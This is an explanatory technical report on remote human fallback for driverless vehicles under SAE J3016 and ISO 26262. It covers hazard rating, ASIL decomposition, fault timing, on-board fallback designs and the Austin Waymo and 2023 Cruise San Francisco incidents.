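# Remote human fallback for driverless vehicles: fail-safe and fail-operational design under ISO 26262

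## Remote fallback, safe states and the terms used here

A driverless car stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. It sends a request to a person in an operations centre, who sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car stays stopped in the lane until that answer arrives. This example comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which sets out the vocabulary that most of the industry now uses.

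Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people who can help when a vehicle is stuck, and engineers often call such people a fallback. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, wrote that remote operation could become "a reliable fallback solution" where the automation reaches its limits. The word has a stricter meaning in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with malfunctioning electronics. There, a fallback is part of the argument that the vehicle will not hurt anyone, so it has to act within a known time, and whatever disabled the main system must not disable the fallback too.

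ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems and grades how strictly engineers must guard against each one. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that misjudge a situation without having a fault.

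### Who drives and who takes over

The driving task is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres, sounding the horn. Choosing the destination is not part of it. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole task without a human driver. SAE International uses the term only for Levels 3, 4 and 5 of its scale, which runs from 0 to 5. Below Level 3, a human driver does part of the task and supervises the rest. A learned driving system is an ADS whose perception or planning relies largely on trained models rather than hand-written rules.

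At Levels 3 and 4 the ADS works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for, while a Level 5 system has no such limit. One example of an ODD in J3016 is a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The fallback is the response when a part fails or the car reaches the edge of its ODD. J3016 treats it as a separate function from driving because a system that can do one may be unable to do the other. A human who performs the fallback can either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An ADS that performs the fallback can only bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The driving needed to reach that condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

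At Level 3, a human is responsible for the fallback. The ADS issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while a "fallback-ready user" takes the controls. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone to intervene. In SAE International's example of Level 4, a driverless car in a city centre has a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and then summons help.

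A car with nobody in the driver's seat can be Level 3 rather than Level 4. J3016 has allowed for this since its 2021 revision, provided that a remote fallback-ready user can respond both to requests from the ADS and to evident failures of the vehicle. The second condition is hard to meet remotely, because the user cannot feel the car pull to one side when a tyre bursts and has only what the sensors and the link deliver.

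A remote human is recognised as the fallback only at Level 3, whereas companies with driverless fleets generally classify their vehicles as Level 4. At Level 4, the remote human assists with the trip and the ADS is responsible for stopping safely. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the system is meant to do, so the level is not evidence that a particular car will always do it.

### Advising, driving and watching

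SAE International defines remote assistance as "information or advice" that a remote human provides when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The ADS still performs the whole driving task, and the fallback if one is needed. In remote driving, a remote human performs part or all of the driving task or the fallback in real time, by steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear, and has the authority to overrule the ADS.

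Several methods lie between these two, and Majstorović and colleagues arranged them by how much of the automation they replace. Under direct control, the car transmits video and the human sends back steering and pedal commands, so the car's own perception and planning need not work. With waypoint guidance, the human clicks points on a camera image or a map, and the car's planner works out how to follow them. With perception modification, the human only outlines a doubtful object and marks the area as free, which would resolve the case of the empty bag.

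The less the remote human does, the more of the ADS must be working. Advice can help a working ADS resolve an ambiguous situation, but it cannot replace a planning computer that has stopped, so remote assistance cannot serve as a backup for many of the faults ISO 26262 covers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, organises its remote assistance as questions and answers. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and sends a question about which lane they close. The human agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent can indicate a closed lane, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The ADS may reject the advice. It may also stop and stay stopped, and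 a roadside crew sometimes then has to retrieve the car by hand.

Seven developers described their practice to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, ruled out remote driving, as did all the others except Tesla, which permits it as a last resort at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. This is close to remote driving, because the agent's prompt moves the car a short distance in a chosen direction. Nobody had used the tool outside training when Waymo wrote to the senator.

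*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) separates the fleet manager, who watches many vehicles and deals with schedules and disruptions, from the remote operator, who handles one vehicle at a time. It cites earlier work arguing that one person cannot do both jobs at once, because understanding a single car's surroundings takes too much attention.

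Waymo's remote assistants only answer requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, does monitor its fleet, but its staff get involved only when a request arrives.

Under either arrangement, remote help depends heavily on the ADS requesting it. Waymo says that its ADS often sends a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that in the vast majority of cases the ADS resolves the situation before the agent replies. This low threshold for requests does not help when the ADS misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty, because it then sends no request and no agent is looking.

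### What happens after a fault

Engineers have long used "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without agreeing on what the terms mean. Stolte and colleagues collected the existing definitions, found that they overlapped and sometimes contradicted one another, and proposed a stricter set. Their definitions are based on the idea of a safe state, which is any state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk.

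They assign the system a value *o(f)* for a given combination of faults *f*. The value is 1 if the system still provides its function in a safe state, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides the function, and −1 otherwise. If the system still provides its function, they compare its available performance, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system, *p*ₙ.

| Behaviour after the fault | Condition | Example |
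|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | A lane-keeping function loses a camera, warns the driver and switches off |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙ | A car loses one of several sensors and continues at a lower speed |
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙ | One of two steering computers fails, and the other steers as well as before |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The only steering computer fails at speed, and nobody is at the wheel |

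Each label holds only for the faults the engineers considered, so one overlooked combination can invalidate it for the whole system. For example, two steering computers provide fail-operational steering if one of them breaks, but if both share a power supply and it fails, the steering fails too.

The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack, so motor A on its own is fail-safe. If motor B can supply the full range of torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only part of that range, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

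Fail-safe behaviour was usually sufficient for driver-assistance functions. For the lane-keeping function in the table, "off" is a safe state only because a driver is already in the seat, watching the road. SAE International expects that driver to resume steering immediately when the function switches itself off.

Without a driver, switching the system off at speed leaves a moving car that nobody is steering. Stolte and colleagues conclude that drivers cannot count as a fallback layer in the safety concept at Level 4 and above. Some part of the vehicle therefore has to keep working long enough to end the trip.

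They analyse one design that does this, an emergency stop system called Safe Halt from a German research project. The normal driving software produces both a trajectory for ordinary driving and an emergency path with a maximum speed for each point along it. If this software can no longer keep the vehicle safe, a selector switches to Safe Halt, which follows the emergency path and adjusts its speed to obstacles detected by an independent perception system. The result is fail-safe for the car as a whole, since the journey ends, but the selector has to be fail-operational because the switch to Safe Halt depends on it. The design involves no remote human.

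### Why a stopped car may not be safe

Safe Halt ends in a minimal risk condition, which the analysis presumes is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to prove this for any given ODD. Among the standards they compared, a 2021 draft of ISO 21448 equated the two terms, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. Stolte and colleagues side with the technical report because a minimal risk condition is the condition in which the vehicle's safety mechanisms leave it, and the risk there may still be above the accepted threshold.

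A stop in the current lane can qualify as a minimal risk condition under J3016, but the risk of a rear-end collision is very different on a quiet side street and in the middle lane of a motorway. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a manoeuvre which takes no account of the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, because it is chosen without assessing the risk.

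A driverless car can also create danger without a collision, for example by blocking an emergency vehicle. Early on 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car attempted a U-turn near the scene, stopped sideways in the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the episode from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. The officer got into the car about 30 seconds later and took nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive into a parking garage. Meanwhile, the ambulance had sought another route. Police said there were no serious consequences, and Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

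The car in Austin was stationary and had hit nobody, so the risk of a crash, which is the risk used to define a minimal risk condition, was fairly low. The people at risk were those waiting for the ambulance, and ISO 26262 counts damage to their health as harm. A person at the scene moved the car. The remote staff could talk to the officer, but Waymo's remote assistants do not drive.

### Five assumptions about the remote human

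Developers mostly deny that safety depends on the remote human. Motional, which develops robotaxis, says it does not use remote assistance as a failsafe. Aurora has a safety requirement that a missing reply from the remote human, whatever the reason, should not affect the safety of the truck, which would pull off the freeway unaided. If every vehicle could always stop unaided in a safe place, the remote human would do little except reduce delays.

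This defence fails in two situations. In the first, stopping does not put the car in a safe state, so someone has to end the stop, and the risk continues until they do. In the second, the remote operator's answer sends a waiting car forward, and a wrong answer can create a danger that did not exist while the car stood still. Safety in both situations depends on the operator, who can count as a fallback in the strict sense only if five assumptions hold.

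1. The operator is fast enough to act before the hazard turns into harm. Waymo gives a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The human part takes longer: from request to answer, Waymo speaks of "a matter of seconds" on average, and an average does not bound the worst case.

2. The operator is reachable, which means that the link works at the moment of need. Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection drops during a session, so a lost link leads straight back to the question of how safe the stop is.

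3. The operator is available. One assistant for 43 cars is ample while requests are short and come at unrelated times, and too few if one event stops many cars together. Zoox tracks the workload of its staff in real time and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary.

4. The operator's answer is correct. Six of the seven developers who wrote to the senator, all except Tesla, state that the ADS can refuse unsafe advice, and this is a real safeguard against an obstacle that the sensors can detect. It is much weaker when the ADS sent the request because it could not interpret the scene, since it then has little to check the answer against.

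5. The operator is independent of the system that needs backing up. Waymo's agents see the road through the car's own cameras, alongside a picture of what its software has detected. A blocked lens can therefore blind the human and the machine together, and an object missing from the software's picture may escape the human as well. Functional safety engineers call this a dependent failure, and a second pair of eyes offers little protection against it when both pairs look through the same glass.

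## A computer failure at 50 km/h, worked through ISO 26262

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h with a passenger in the back. The street bends gently, cars are coming the other way, and the pavement is busy. A hardware fault then stops the main driving computer, which runs perception, planning and motion control. The steering and brakes still work, but they receive no further commands.

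Under ISO 26262, engineers first rate how dangerous a failure would be if the car had no protection against it, then choose the protection. The rating determines how strictly they must develop it. A remote human could have a role at several points in this process, with different conditions at each.

### Rating the hazard

The analysis covers an "item", the system or group of systems that performs a vehicle function. Here the item is the ADS together with the steering and brakes that carry out its commands. Engineers pair each malfunction of the item with a driving situation and rate the combination for severity, exposure and controllability. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applies this procedure for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and reproduces the tables it relies on.

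Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). One method in the standard assigns S3 if there is more than a 10% chance of an injury graded 5 or 6 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale that runs from 0 to 6. A car that drifts out of its lane on this street could hit an oncoming car at a closing speed of 100 km/h or run into people on the pavement, so the severity is S3.

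Exposure is rated from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where this malfunction would be dangerous. A taxi spends much of its working day in city traffic, which gives E4, the highest class. The rating does not depend on how often the computer fails, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by fitting a more reliable computer.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with support from external measures. C0 means controllable in general, C1 simply controllable, C2 normally controllable, and C3 difficult to control or uncontrollable. Engineers usually attach percentages to these classes. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, citing an annex to the standard, reports that C1 means at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually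 avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90% can, and C3 means fewer than 90% can.

For a hazard of severity S3, exposure and controllability then give the ASIL:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. Throughout the full table, including the lower severities, the rating depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. With nobody able to intervene, the computer failure scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

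If a remote operator justified lowering the controllability rating to C2, the requirement would fall to ASIL C, and at C1 it would fall to ASIL B. Either change would save a great deal of development work, and the manufacturer has few other ways to lower the ASIL because a city taxi cannot avoid city traffic. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a critique of the rating method, identifies controllability as the critical factor and finds it unclear how engineers should support a particular controllability rating with evidence.

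Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard for controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They assumed C3 because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. They also assumed C3 at Level 3, and at Level 2 if the design does not ensure that the driver stays attentive, even though in both cases a driver is within reach of the wheel. One study they reviewed found that an inattentive driver takes about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, while others suggested that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. If C2 is not justified for a driver in the car, it is hard to see why it would be for a remote operator.

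Their rating also depends on their assumption that no other system on board could rescue the car, which they made because no regulation requires one. They acknowledge that such a system could improve controllability if it is sufficiently independent.

### What it would take to credit the operator

ISO's note on the definition lists the driver, passengers and people near the outside of the vehicle as examples of the "persons involved". A remote operator is none of these, but the note's wording, "can include", leaves the list open, so a manufacturer could argue that the operator also counts as a person involved.

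The manufacturer would then have to show that the operator averts the harm in at least 90% of cases, counting every step from the fault to the car's response. Suppose that the link works in 98% of such failures, that an operator is free and watching in 95%, and that this operator reacts correctly and in time in 95%. If these are independent, all three happen in about 88% of cases, and the rating stays at C3. With equal percentages, each would have to be about 96.5% for C2, or 99.7% for C1.

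To demonstrate a success rate of 90% with 95% confidence, a developer needs 29 consecutive trials without a failure, and demonstrating 99% takes 299. The operators should not know that a fault is coming and should work with the delays and workload of a normal shift, since a rested operator who expects the fault would show only what is possible under ideal conditions.

The comparison to a driver has a more basic problem, which is that a remote operator has no mechanical connection to the brakes or steering. In a car with conventional hydraulic brakes, pressing the pedal creates brake pressure directly, whatever the computers are doing. Many cars also have a steering column that connects the wheel to the tyres. These mechanical paths make a driver useful when electronics fail. A remote operator's commands all have to pass through a modem and some on-board computer before they reach the steering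 or brakes.

If that computer has failed, the operator can do nothing. The manufacturer can fit a separate computer to receive remote commands, but such a computer could also apply the brakes without waiting for the operator.

### The first five seconds

ISO 26262 divides the time after a fault into intervals, and its guidelines in Part 10 include a timing model for them. The fault detection time interval runs from the fault until the system detects it. The fault reaction time interval runs from detection until the item reaches a safe state or starts emergency operation. Together, they must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from the fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

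For the taxi, the fault-tolerant time interval depends on the road. Suppose the side of the car is 0.7 m from the lane marking on a bend with a radius *R* of 150 m. If the steering goes slack and the car runs straight on, it drifts sideways by roughly *s*²/(2*R*) over a distance *s*, so it reaches the marking after about 14.5 m. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), that takes just over one second. The interval would be longer on a straight, empty road, but the designer has to work with the shortest plausible one.

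Suppose also that an on-board monitor detects after 0.1 seconds that the main computer has gone silent, and that a fallback computer is in control 0.2 seconds later. If the fallback computer brakes at 3 m/s², a firm but not violent rate, the car takes 13.9/3 ≈ 4.6 seconds to stop and covers 13.9²/(2 × 3) ≈ 32 m.

| Time after the fault | Event | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The main computer stops | 0 m |
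| 0.1 s | The monitor detects the fault | 1.4 m |
| 0.3 s | The fallback computer takes control and begins to brake | 4.2 m |
| Just over 1 s | A car with no fallback would cross the lane marking | 14.5 m |
| 4.9 s | The car comes to a standstill in its lane | 36 m |

The 4.6 seconds of braking are emergency operation, the limited operation that keeps the car safe between the reaction to the fault and the safe state. The standard also defines an emergency operation tolerant time interval, the longest the item can stay in this mode without unreasonable risk. One reason for the limit is that the fallback computer now has no backup of its own, so the chance of a second failure grows the longer the car drives.

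Pulling over takes longer than stopping in the lane. A car that slows to 20 km/h needs 36 seconds to reach a lay-by 200 m away. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work saying that the search for a safe stopping place has no definite limit and could take several minutes. The fallback has to see, steer and brake throughout, so pulling over requires much more equipment than stopping in the lane.

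A remote operator cannot act within the first second. At the median one-way delays that Waymo reports, sending a picture to the operator and a command back takes between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, excluding the operator's response time. In experiments, operators took seconds to respond. By the time an operator understands what is happening, the car has either braked by itself or left its lane.

During a longer pull-over, an operator could perhaps suggest a better place to stop. The car would still have to steer and brake itself throughout, and be able to finish the manoeuvre without a suggestion.

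### Safety mechanism or external measure

Even if the operator does not lower the hazard rating, a manufacturer might try to use the operator to meet the resulting requirement. The operator would then be part of a safety mechanism, a technical means of detecting faults and controlling their effects. Brewer and colleagues list detecting a fault and warning the driver among the standard's strategies, so an alarm on an operator's screen might qualify.

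A warning reduces the risk only if the person who receives it can act in time, and in this case the remote operator cannot. If the safety case depends on the warning, the modem, the network and the operator's console all become part of the protection against an ASIL D hazard. The manufacturer would have to develop them accordingly, including the parts of the network that a mobile phone company owns.

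The remaining possibility is an external measure, which is separate from the item and reduces the risk that the item creates. For example, electronic stability control can serve as an external measure for a fault in another chassis system, if it is available and sufficiently independent. Even a control centre hundreds of kilometres away may not be separate enough, because its picture of the road and its commands both pass through the car.

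The manufacturer also cannot treat the remote operator as both part of the item and external to it. Engineers rate the hazard without counting the item's own safety mechanisms, so a remote operations system that is part of the ADS cannot improve the rating. If the manufacturer defines the system as external, it may improve the rating, but only with evidence that it is available at the moment of failure and does not depend on what has failed.

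### Splitting ASIL D between two elements

Developing one computer to ASIL D is expensive, but ISO 26262 permits an alternative called ASIL decomposition. Engineers give redundant requirements to two elements, which must be sufficiently independent and each able to achieve the safety goal alone, and develop both to a lower ASIL. In this example, the safety goal might be that the car never loses control of its steering and braking while moving.

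An ASIL D requirement can be split into two ASIL B requirements, written B(D) + B(D), where the letter in brackets is the original level. It can also be split into C(D) + A(D) or D(D) + QM(D). In the last case, one element must meet the full ASIL D requirement, and the other can be developed under ordinary quality management (QM).

The taxi could have two B(D) computers, each able to stop the car. The operator cannot replace one of them under the standard, because ISO's guidelines use "element" to mean a system, a component, a hardware part or a software unit. A person is none of these and therefore has no ASIL. Engineers can review how a company wrote a piece of software or measure how often a chip fails. Training, rest periods and supervision can make an operator more dependable, but the standard has no method for converting these measures into a B(D) rating.

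The equipment around the operator can have an ASIL, but the operator must still use a B(D) console correctly within the fault-tolerant time interval. Some engineers propose treating the radio link as not safety-rated at all. In the taxi, that would amount to D(D) + QM(D): the car would have to meet the whole safety requirement itself, and the operator would be useful but not needed for safety.

The independence condition matters because two computers can fail from the same cause. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes dependent failures as those whose probability of occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities. If each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, that product makes a failure of both in the same minute look almost impossible, but it is not a valid estimate if one voltage spike can destroy both.

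ISO 26262 distinguishes two ways the computer and the modem can fail together. In a cascading failure, one element's failure makes another fail, for example when a failing computer floods the car's network with meaningless messages and the modem can no longer send. In a common cause failure, a single event disables both elements. The 2011 edition treated the two as mutually exclusive, while the 2018 edition recognises that a cascading failure can be the root of a common cause failure. A broken power regulator, for instance, can take down both the main computer and the modem, so the remote operator loses the video feed just as the car loses the computer that was driving it.

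Elements can also fail in the same way, which can hide the failure. In ISO's example, a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, so it detects nothing if both sensors drift similarly. A frozen camera image could mislead a planner and an operator in the same way.

Dependent failure analysis is the systematic search for such links, and engineers must complete it before they can rely on decomposition. For a remote operator, it would have to cover everything from the camera to the brakes, including the phone masts and the control centre's power supply.

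### Ten failures in a billion hours

ASIL D also sets a target for random hardware failures, which should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours (a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour). Electronics engineers often write this as 10 FIT. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines one FIT as one failure in a billion device-hours. A fleet of 3,000 taxis running around the clock accumulates about 26 million hours a year, so at the limit it would have one such failure roughly every four years.

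ISO notes that decomposition does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures. Two B(D) computers may each have had a less demanding development process, but together they must still meet the ASIL D target.

Suppose the main computer stops once in 100,000 hours of driving, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The 3,000 taxis would have about 260 such failures a year, or five a week. To get below the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fallback must fail less than once in every 1,000 of these failures. An operator who averted the harm 99% of the time, enough for C1, would leave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target. This fleet would then have two or three dangerous failures a year.

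The official metric counts only hardware failures, so it cannot include the operator. But the same arithmetic requires the fallback to be at least ten times more reliable than a person performing well, who makes about one error in a hundred. The car also misses the target if even one in 500 failures of the main computer disables the fallback too, however reliable the fallback is on its own.

### The 2018 text and its successor

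The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, from 2018. Brewer and colleagues used the first, from 2011, so their clause numbers are out of date, although the procedure is the same. In the current Part 3, as ISO's table of contents shows, hazard analysis and risk assessment have moved from clause 7 to clause 6, and the functional safety concept has moved from clause 8 to clause 7. Hazards are now classified in 6.4.3. Part 9 contains the rules for decomposition and for analysing dependent failures. The definition of controllability did not change between the editions.

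The 2018 edition added guidance on fault tolerance, including a clause in Part 10 on functions that must remain available after a fault. Whether this is enough for driverless cars is disputed. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the standard's relevance to highly automated vehicles as the subject of a "controversial debate".

ISO is drafting a third edition of ISO 26262. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it would need to cover. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened 12-week ballots on the drafts of Part 8, which deals with supporting processes, and Part 10, so both ballots run until early January 2027. According to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project listing by the German standards institute, the working title of Part 3 has changed from "Concept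 phase" to "Product development at the item level".

The revision may give clearer guidance on Level 4 and on people outside the vehicle. The timing argument would still hold if the definitions changed, because it depends on the distance between the car and the oncoming traffic.

### What has to be on board

Brewer and colleagues describe a fail-safe design with two controllers that compare their results. If the results differ, the system moves to a safe state, because the comparison doesn't show which controller is right. With three controllers, the two that agree can outvote the faulty one, and the car can keep driving. Fu and colleagues point out that the Boeing 777 uses this arrangement for its flight controls, but they consider it too expensive for cars. Car makers therefore look for designs in which the backup is simpler than the main system.

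One option is a primary computer with a fallback computer. Each needs to detect its own faults and then stop sending commands, because a broken computer that keeps sending steering commands is worse than one that sends none. The fallback can run all the time or start when needed. Running it permanently uses energy and wears it out, but a computer that takes 20 seconds to start is too slow if the fault-tolerant interval is one second. A compromise is to keep the fallback in standby and continuously supply it with the data it needs to take over.

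In a doer/checker design, the doer, which can be a learned driving system, proposes a path, and a simpler checker tests whether the path is safe. If it is not, a simple and highly dependable system stops the car. With this design, the developer does not have to prove that a large neural network meets ASIL D. Fu and colleagues object that the design depends on an ideal monitor. A doer that has stopped sending output, as in the taxi, is easy to detect, but it is much harder to catch one that plans a smooth path through a pedestrian the perception software has missed, particularly if the checker gets its list of objects from the same software.

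The simplex architecture also combines a sophisticated controller with a simple one. Engineers originally developed it so that they could replace control software while a machine was running. Its decision logic monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still regain control. In the taxi, the simple controller and the decision logic must run on hardware separate from the main computer. If they ran on the main computer, they would protect against a bad software update but would stop when its hardware failed.

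Fu and colleagues' own design has several fallback levels. The nominal channel does the ordinary driving. A safety channel manoeuvres the car using simpler algorithms, its own sensors and a second network, while an emergency channel uses no sensors and only stops the car. Monitors at different levels check the software, the processors and the vehicle as a whole, so a single faulty monitor does not disable the protection. The design is meant to survive combinations of two and sometimes three faults.

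They modelled the switching between four operating modes in a formal language and proved five safety requirements against the model. Such a proof covers every sequence of events that the model allows, which road testing cannot do. It applies only to the switching logic, so it does not show that the safety sensors will detect a cyclist or that two supposedly separate networks share no connector.

A second computer is of little use without working actuators. Brewer and colleagues stress that a fail-operational driving system needs steering and brakes that also survive a fault. They mention braking the wheels on one side as a substitute for electronic steering, but judge elsewhere in the study that this is unlikely to give more than minimal sideways control. It may keep a car roughly in its lane while it brakes, but it is poorly suited to a pull-over that lasts half a minute.

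### After the car has stopped

The designs leave different amounts of work for the remote human, depending mainly on where the car can get to and what still functions when it arrives.

| On-board design | Likely stopping place | What remains for the remote human |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback computer with its own sensors | Shoulder or parking space, if one is near | Speak to the passenger and arrange recovery |
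| Doer/checker with a simple stopping system | Current lane | Assess the surroundings, alert police and send a crew |
| Simplex on separate hardware | Current lane, or the shoulder if the simple controller can change lanes | The same, and decide whether to allow a restart |
| Emergency channel without sensors | Current lane, wherever braking ends | Find out what happened, possibly with no picture |

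None of these cars can easily move again. Remote assistance cannot help because the planner no longer works, and remote driving needs video, a data link and a computer that passes on the driver's commands. The fallback computer might provide these, but it no longer has a backup, so the next fault may turn what Stolte and colleagues would call a fail-degraded car into a fail-unsafe one.

At very low speed, a remote human could plausibly count as someone who controls the hazard, if there is clear space around the car. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car is limited to 2 miles per hour. At that speed the car covers about 0.9 m per second and can brake to a halt within 15 cm, and most collisions are less severe. If the operator needs two seconds to react, the car travels less than 2 m in that time, compared with 28 m at 50 km/h.

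While the taxi is stopped in its lane, the drivers approaching from behind are the ones who can avert a collision, so controllability now depends on how early they can see the car. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a recommended method for rating motion-control systems, covers only collision-related hazards, so a team that relied on it alone would overlook cases like the blocked ambulance in Austin.

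If the stopping place is not a safe state, emergency operation continues after the car stops. The manufacturer then has to state how long the car may stand there before the risk becomes unreasonable. That limit could be hours in a parking bay and a few minutes in a traffic lane, and it has to include the time a crew needs to reach the car. A remote human can help on this timescale by answering the passenger, calling the police and getting the car removed before the time runs out.

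## Cruise in San Francisco, where an automatic pull-over caused harm

In the worked example, a computer failed and the car braked to a stop in its lane, but developers usually prefer to get the car out of traffic. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Investigators found no failed part in the car.

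Cruise (2024) released an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis relies on data from Cruise, and Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for technology law, pointed out that it is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), merges the investigation's several timelines into one.

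### The crash, second by second

The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the far crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian without braking and later fled.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
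|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | The pedestrian leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian | 18.6 mph |
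| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian | Braking |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car | Moving |
| 5.8 s | The mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

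The robotaxi accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that the lane would be clear in time. Koopman notes that California's road rules require a driver to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's route, not with each other.

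Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have avoided the pedestrian even by reacting to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. If the robotaxi had braked when the Nissan struck the pedestrian, it would have had about 23 m to stop from 17.6 mph. It would have needed about 7 m at 0.44 g, the average deceleration it later achieved. Exponent also calculates that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed, would have avoided contact, but no human driver could have reacted instantly to the landing.

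### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, where the car was struck and how severe the impact was, then chose a response. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was. A side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulled over to the edge of the road.

To locate the impact, the software used the object's tracked position just before contact. By then, the pedestrian was so close that the robotaxi's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed the pedestrian beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

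The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but a second error led it to do so. Its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. Its account implies that the car would probably have stayed where it was if either the impact assessment or the map had been correct.

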